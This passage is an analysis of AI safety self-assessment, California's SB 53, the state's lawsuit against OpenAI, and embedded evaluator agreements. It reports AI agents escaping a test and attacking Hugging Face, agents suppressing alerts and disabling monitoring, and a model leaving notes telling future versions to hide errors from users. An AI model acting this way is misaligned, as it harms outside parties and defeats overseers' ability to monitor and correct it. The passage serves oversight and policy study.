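A reasonable argument for this is that if one developer stops while equally capable rivals continue, dangerous models will still be built, possibly by less careful companies. But Anthropic would have been most tempted to break its pledge to pause when rivals were close, and the new version removes the pledge in that situation. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and outsiders can hardly check this without seeing every company's unreleased models.

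Anthropic has sought outside opinions on some of its judgements. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, but Gomez and colleagues write that the review relied mainly on responses to a detailed list of assumptions rather than direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. METR has also disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

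In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. In principle, they could see how Anthropic makes decisions as well as its test results. However, Accenture also helps another part of Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses. In the leniency model, that work adds to V, the value of what the assessor could lose after a harsh report. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention this potential conflict of interest.

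OpenAI has made some decisions under its own rules that went against its commercial interests. In September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", a level above "High", for cybersecurity risk, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If OpenAI always judged in its own favour, it would probably have given GPT-6 Astra a lower rating and released GPT-6.1 Astra as planned.

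These decisions are evidence that judging its own safety can sometimes constrain a company, but the framework may not be the only reason for them. OpenAI made them after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then it was under heavy public scrutiny and had reason to fear regulators and lawsuits. It also decided for itself how long its restraint lasted. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a complaint by the state, reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

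Outsiders can see when a company restricts a model, but they have no good way to check a company's decision that a model is safe. In Gujarat, the researchers spotted invented pollution readings because suspiciously many plants had readings just below the legal limit. A similar pattern is unlikely to appear in frontier AI, because each developer releases only a few models and changes its tests as the models improve.

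Researchers can at least compare companies' promises with what the companies publish. Wang and colleagues (2025) used public information to score companies on their voluntary 2023 commitments to the White House. These scores have the same weakness as the search for bias audits in New York, since a company may get a low score either because it broke a promise or because it kept the promise but published no proof.

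### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, legally binds large AI developers to safety frameworks they write themselves. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to its text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its strictest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from those that do not (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

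One developer's framework might promise constant monitoring of its most dangerous models, while another's promises a weekly review. If both check once a week, only the first has broken its framework. The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard, since a company can "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

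The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds, its safeguards, and the risks of using a model internally. Another is the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the company does not have to use any. The other main duties also give it some discretion.

| Duty of a large developer | Room left to the company |
|---|---|
| Review the framework at least once a year | It may change the framework at any time, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it |
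| Publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments and the part outsiders played | It may remove trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full version for five years |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months | It may set another reasonable schedule, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The definition excludes many incidents in which nobody dies or gets hurt |
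| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | The ban does not cover a reasonable statement made in good faith |

SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its safety framework, which makes the framework easier to weaken. On a literal reading, a company could relax a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 5 March, and publish the change on 31 March. It would still have to publish a report on the model on 5 March, which might reveal the change. These duties do not stop a company from removing even a central promise if it publishes the new version and a justification. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

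The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than it sounds. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means an incident on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
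- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If an AI agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone, its developer may not have to report the incident unless the deception clause applies. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but a low total would be weak evidence that companies have their models under control.

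SB 53 leaves less uncertainty about who is covered than New York's hiring law does, because revenue and computing power are easier to measure than whether software "substantially assists" a decision. Outsiders still may not know exactly how much computing a company used. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether people outside a company could verify that the company is covered.

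The law doesn't require anyone to audit a developer's compliance, so the chance of exposure (d in the leniency model) depends heavily on employees, outside watchdogs and the Attorney General. It does protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management who know what the company did.

### The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity risk.

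OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It based that judgement on its proxy tests and the opinions of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

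OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that it was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new one lacked autonomy. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

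OpenAI may have honestly read its framework this way all along. But it wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results, and it released the clarification alongside the model that needed it. New York employers are more constrained because they have to interpret a phrase that somebody else wrote.

Good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements, but the duty to comply with the framework is separate. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have described its compliance honestly and still have broken the law. Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

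### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of incidents in which its agents acted without authorisation. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first lawsuit by a state over these cyberattacks. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, neither written for AI.

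California is suing OpenAI under two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. The other law concerns public nuisance, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's testing puts anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer at risk. Dickinson would rather rely on general laws of this kind.

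California's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped. California also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies by never setting up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. It is for the court to decide whether this broke the framework or any law.

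OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor.

It is hard to tell how many of the incidents were serious because, according to California, OpenAI refused to give details. The state alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. NPR reports that the figure is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found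 them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems hacked into places they should not have, but that does not settle whether OpenAI misled anyone. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that, according to Pusateri, OpenAI's steps since July included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. He also said that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* notes that OpenAI had called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised to test its agents in more isolated environments.

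California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The state's other demands could matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order requiring safer testing. Such an order would replace some of OpenAI's judgement with a court's.

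### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

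The Accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for companies that ignore it. Its promise of an outside assessor is also loose, because the industry has no common standard for what assessors may see or what their reports must include. A company could plausibly claim to have kept the promise after either a few days of testing or a year-long audit.

Under SB 53, California could penalise a large developer for breaking these promises if the developer had copied them into its safety framework. But adding them would be voluntary, and the developer could later remove them.

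### Internal audit departments

Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies set up internal audit departments, as banks and publicly listed companies commonly do. Internal auditors may be employees, but they report to the board of directors, which makes them less dependent on the managers whose work they check. They can also have more access than most outsiders, because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the company.

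| Kind of audit | What the auditors check | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal the model's real abilities and filters block harmful answers | Examines the source of the danger | Needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date fastest |
| System | Whether security, logging, monitoring and emergency responses work | Tests the safeguards in real use | Cannot show how dangerous the model is |
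| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and follow the framework | Cheap, and stays accurate longest | Can approve good procedures while the technology fails |

An auditor who checks only a company's governance, such as its written policies, can miss serious failures in practice. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

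A system audit would test for the kind of failure California alleges at OpenAI. The auditor could have an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action, such as contacting an outside website, and see whether an alarm goes off and how quickly anyone responds. If OpenAI's monitoring was as weak as California claims, this test might have exposed the problem before Hugging Face did. The auditor would also need to check whether agents could interfere with the alarm. According to Scripps News, Bonta's complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

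Keeping up with model releases is a problem for any such department. Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. The paper recommends more frequent checks after serious incidents or for the riskiest areas. It also recommends quick reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, which is roughly 40% to 50% of the time between releases.

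Choosing between employees and an outside firm as auditors also involves a trade-off. Employees know the systems and can work with secret material, but people outside the company may see their audits as the company judging itself. An engineer who joins the audit team might also have to inspect safeguards she helped design, unless the company imposes a waiting period. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may know less about the technology, and the company has to trust it with sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed.

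These are sensible designs, but the paper compares them only in theory and does not test any of them at an AI company. Boeing's experience gives some reason for caution. Its authorised representatives were also employees with inside knowledge, and some of them noticed the weaknesses of MCAS but did not tell the FAA. Internal auditors would be better able to report bad news, since they could take it to the board without going through managers. But the directors might want a quick release as much as the managers do, and they would have no general duty to show the audit to a regulator or the public.

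Internal audit is most promising when a company's leaders wrongly believe that their safeguards work and would want to know that they don't. It protects much less when the leaders already know about a problem and have decided to accept it. SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to describe the internal practices that ensure the developer follows it. A developer that promised an internal audit department in its framework would have to maintain one, at least until it changed the framework.

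## Outside evaluators inside an AI company: OpenAI in 2026

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models from outside the company, often shortly before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal models, data and staff. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let people from four organisations work as embedded evaluators. The agreements give more access than most earlier arrangements, but less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised two months before.

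### The attack on Hugging Face and the outside investigation

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

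OpenAI then let three outsiders examine what had happened. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety. METR published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

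Mother Jones reports that the investigators at first had only two days on site, and that two further invitations brought the total to six. To read all 70,000 messages in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read one about every seven seconds for eight hours a day. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators say have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are doing when many of them work together.

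These limits matter more for the conclusion about what the agents were trying to do than for the counts of messages and participating agents. Anyone with the logs can redo the counts, but the conclusion depends on interpreting the records, and mistakes by the AI readers could have distorted it.

METR and Redwood were also inside OpenAI that summer for a separate exercise, described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood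 had not verified the fixes.

This exercise is good evidence that inside access is useful, because someone who could only send questions to a released model would have had little chance of finding these faults. But the public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared more than two months after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed a small technical detail or an alarming finding.

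AI companies had controlled publication in earlier work too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to control the speed of development. He proposed that companies first host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised independent evaluators "employee-like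 access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

That phrase has no agreed meaning. Employees don't have unlimited access, but one who works on safety can usually look through the relevant code, read colleagues' messages, and ask someone about an odd result without getting approval first. An evaluator with similar freedom could follow a lead that nobody expected when the work began.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an outside evaluator might need to work inside an AI company. Apollo tests AI models for "scheming", or covertly working against their developers. The paper argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before the public can. The danger may also depend on the company's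 procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs.

Apollo Research was cautious about the pledges, warning in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight when making decisions.

Anthropic's evaluators from Accenture are due to have access closer to an employee's, but the arrangement has a weakness in that Accenture has other business with Anthropic. OpenAI chose organisations that specialise in AI research, though it gave them narrower access. Anthropic has also had specialist scrutiny from METR, which in November published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by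 itself.

Before OpenAI announced its agreements, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking AI companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signatories also suggested that each company admit several groups of evaluators and give them all the same access as its own safety staff. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

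This last request would help with lenient reporting, a problem in many kinds of audit. If two groups with the same access examine the same question, each can expose a lenient report by the other, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

### METR's proposal and the October dismissals

In October METR published a proposal for assessing how a developer's AI agents might misbehave, including the worst plausible outcomes. Under the proposal, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, this included the company's simulation tools and the code that trains its models. METR's proposal is a more useful standard than Altman's phrase because it names things that a company can provide or refuse.

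The same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, and OpenAI denied the connection. An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right, since a company may have other reasons to dismiss someone who has also spoken to an evaluator.

The dispute could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's denial is true. Employees deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a problem may judge the risk to themselves by what they believe happened to their colleagues. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives worried about similar risks. An evaluator who depends on employees for leads needs them to feel safe, and only the company can do much to reassure them.

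### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day that California sued it over the actions of its agents. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

In its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI offered assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. The table combines OpenAI's and the assessors' descriptions. A "checkpoint" is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that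 rewards a model for good results.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Staff and time | What OpenAI will show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones and checkpoints; relevant code, training data, test results and monitoring records |
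| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed; a second assessment would test the monitors | A first phase covering OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (scoring well in a way the developer did not intend) | A team on site for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one used only internally; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
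| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers in a continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo will look for evidence of scheming by examining whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the model, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project as a continuation of earlier joint research with OpenAI. One reason to look is that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes for future versions advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, as UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

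Transluce will check OpenAI's tests. As an invented example, suppose one test flags 70 of 1,000 conversations as deceptive. Transluce could read the model's "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before answering, and find deception in another 30. The test would have caught only 70% of the cases. Someone who saw only the company's published figure of 7% could not discover this, and might wrongly conclude that the model rarely deceives people.

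METR's assignment comes closest to an open-ended search. METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments, within the chosen training run and the agreed access. But Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. An assessment of one training run, even the largest, also can't show how OpenAI trains or uses all its models.

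Goodfire's role is harder to call an independent assessment. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that helps to debug a model has a stake in the model's success. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer even if the public learns little from it about the risks that remain.

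Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. The absence of a fee doesn't reduce V, the value of the future relationship, to zero. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that both sides intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not finalised the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the next one.

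### Who the assessors may talk to

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce can likewise speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

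Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Suppose an engineer who isn't on the approved list knows that a monitor was switched off for a week. An assessor who could read Slack might find her complaint to a colleague. If assessors couldn't read Slack, she would have to approach Apollo herself. Apollo would then have to involve OpenAI before discussing it properly, which would probably reveal her identity. After the October dismissals, she might well decide to keep quiet. Boeing's representatives faced a similar obstacle when they wanted to talk to FAA engineers.

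OpenAI has told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. That would help Apollo if it already knew who had the information, but much less if it had no reason to suspect a problem.

Apollo says in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that it also can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the invented example, Apollo could report the week without monitoring if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs were incomplete, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

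This rule is defensible, because employees can be mistaken or have a grievance, and Apollo shouldn't publish a rumour as a finding. But an assessor could label unreliable testimony as unconfirmed without giving the company a say in whether to publish it. The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook took the opposite approach to this rule by limiting the assessor's reliance on what managers said.

### What the assessors may publish

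The two most detailed sets of published terms are those of Apollo and Transluce.

| Term | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access | OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; Transluce will publish what it requested and the outcome |
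| Redactions | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publishing | Apollo needs confirmation or independent evidence for what employees say | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
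| Explaining the limits | Apollo can say how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The right to explain the limits is a clear improvement on the summer exercise, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo calls it "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the deal. Readers can then see that something was redacted, so OpenAI may be more reluctant to ask for redactions.

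Readers still lose information when an omission is disclosed. In the earlier invented example, Transluce found that a test caught 70% of deceptive conversations. If OpenAI asked it to remove the figures, Transluce might report publicly only that the test missed a substantial share. Readers could not tell whether that meant 30% or 80%, and other researchers could not check the calculation. The phrase "other non-public information" could also cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, since evaluators are embedded to see things that are not public.

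The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Apollo argued for embedded evaluation on the grounds that some of the worst dangers arise before release. Under these terms, if Transluce found that a model used only inside OpenAI deceived its users more often than any released model, it could not publish the result.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than OpenAI's managers would still read them. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. In this respect Transluce resembles an internal auditor who reports to the directors. The committee can act only if its members are willing to overrule the company's executives, and the public may not find out whether they did.

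### How the terms compare with the promise

OpenAI did not deliver what Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has little reason to understate what it negotiated. OpenAI linked the programme to the looser White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz therefore suspects the company of retreating to the weaker promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to a stronger programme.

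The pilots offer some of the access of AAL-2, the second level on the assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, but not its breadth. Each covers a narrow question using evidence that OpenAI helped to select. They could catch honest mistakes in those areas, but would be much less likely to detect deliberate concealment, because a company could leave the relevant people and records out of the agreed scope.

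Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI negotiated different terms with each assessor, and argues that an independent investigation would not give the company so much say over what is investigated. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.) Some difference is sensible, since a team studying training needs different records from a team studying tests. But because the assessors have different questions and evidence, none can fully check another's findings. Apollo and METR may overlap, since both will look for misbehaviour in training, and a disagreement between them would be informative if they examined the same run.

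### Arguments for accepting the limits

OpenAI set up the programme voluntarily, and Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome it for that reason, even though it breaks the September pledge. He considers all four organisations good choices and their investigations valuable. If critics treat a limited programme as worse than none, other companies may conclude that it is safer to admit nobody. OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

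Some restrictions also protect legitimate secrets. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The worry is reasonable, because few organisations can do this work and some assess competing companies. It justifies vetting evaluators and keeping devices on the premises. It is a weaker reason for limiting which employees evaluators can meet, since OpenAI already trusts them with unreleased models and training data.

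The case for voluntary programmes also has some support from people who study regulation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. That can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. But a company in a voluntary programme can also do the minimum, and it can set that minimum itself. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, argues that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that a company runs mainly to reassure the public.

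She has also heard evaluators describe pressure to stay on good terms with the companies, and quoted them as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This is second-hand and doesn't identify any finding that an evaluator softened, but it matches what the leniency model predicts for evaluators who depend on a few companies for access. The credibility of the four organisations is some protection, since hiding a serious problem would damage their reputations, though reputation did not always restrain credit rating agencies.

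### Apollo's complaint

By early December, Apollo had publicly complained about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

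If Meinke is right, the restriction would undermine most of the project. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion. But they would provide little evidence about whether tests could provoke subversion, whether it had happened during internal use, or whether OpenAI would have noticed. Apollo would have to report that it could not assess those questions, as some auditors of online platforms did for systemic risk.

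The complaint is also evidence that dependence on OpenAI did not stop Apollo from criticising it, even less than three weeks after the announcement, when Apollo still needed its cooperation. Apollo's right to discuss its conditions publicly probably made this easier. Outsiders could hear about the disagreement while there was still time to widen the access, but OpenAI would decide whether to do so.

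## Whether evaluators have the means: the British and American government institutes

Apollo's dispute with OpenAI is about access, but an evaluator with perfect access can still lack the people, time or tests to use it. Apollo has six people and four months for its work at OpenAI, and wider access would give them more to read but no more time to read it. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), both test frontier models before release. Although governments can raise taxes and pass laws, neither institute can make a company hand over a model, and the British one has roughly eight times as much money as the American one.

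### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator's capacity is easier to judge in parts, each of which an outsider could in principle check.

| Requirement | What an outsider could check | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | How many people can design and run tests of frontier models, and whether their pay competes with the AI companies' | The evaluator reuses old tests or borrows the company's |
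| Money | The yearly budget and who provides it | The evaluator depends on the companies it tests |
| Computing power | How many attempts at each task it can afford | It mistakes luck for ability, or bad luck for the lack of it |
| Access before release | Working days with the model, and whether it is the version the public will get | The report comes too late or describes a different model |
| Secure premises | Whether thieves can get in and AI agents can get out | Companies withhold their secrets, or a test harms outsiders |
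| Legal power | Whether it can demand models and records, and what a refusal costs the company | The company decides what it examines |
| Sound tests | Whether scores predict what the model does in real use | The evaluator reports a precise number that means little |

A strength in one row rarely makes up for a weakness in another. A well-funded evaluator with four days to test a model will still write a hurried report, and even highly skilled staff can't test a model that the developer withholds.

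The cost of computing power is easy to overlook because it used to be small. If an evaluator sets a model 200 long tasks, repeats each one ten times because results vary, and spends $50 on computing per attempt, one evaluation would cost $100,000, excluding salaries. Twenty evaluations a year would cost $2 million, a fifth of the American centre's budget.

### Money and staff

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at about £66 million a year and reports that the government provided £240 million in 2025. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spent evenly over four years, the new money would raise the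 institute's annual budget by nearly half.

Private evaluators have also become richer. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

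| Organisation | Money |
|---|---|
| American centre | $10 million a year |
| British institute | About £66 million a year, plus the £120 million promised in October 2026 |
| METR | $13.6 million in 2024; about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 |
| One of the largest AI companies | $10 million to $50 million is 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI |

The last row comes from Koivula and Tlaie's proposal for a common fund. Even its lower end implies capital spending of $20 billion, 2,000 times the American centre's budget. Most of that money buys data centres, so an evaluator doesn't need to match it, but an evaluator does need to hire people these companies also want.

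METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports. The British institute may face the same shortage, even with its extra £120 million.

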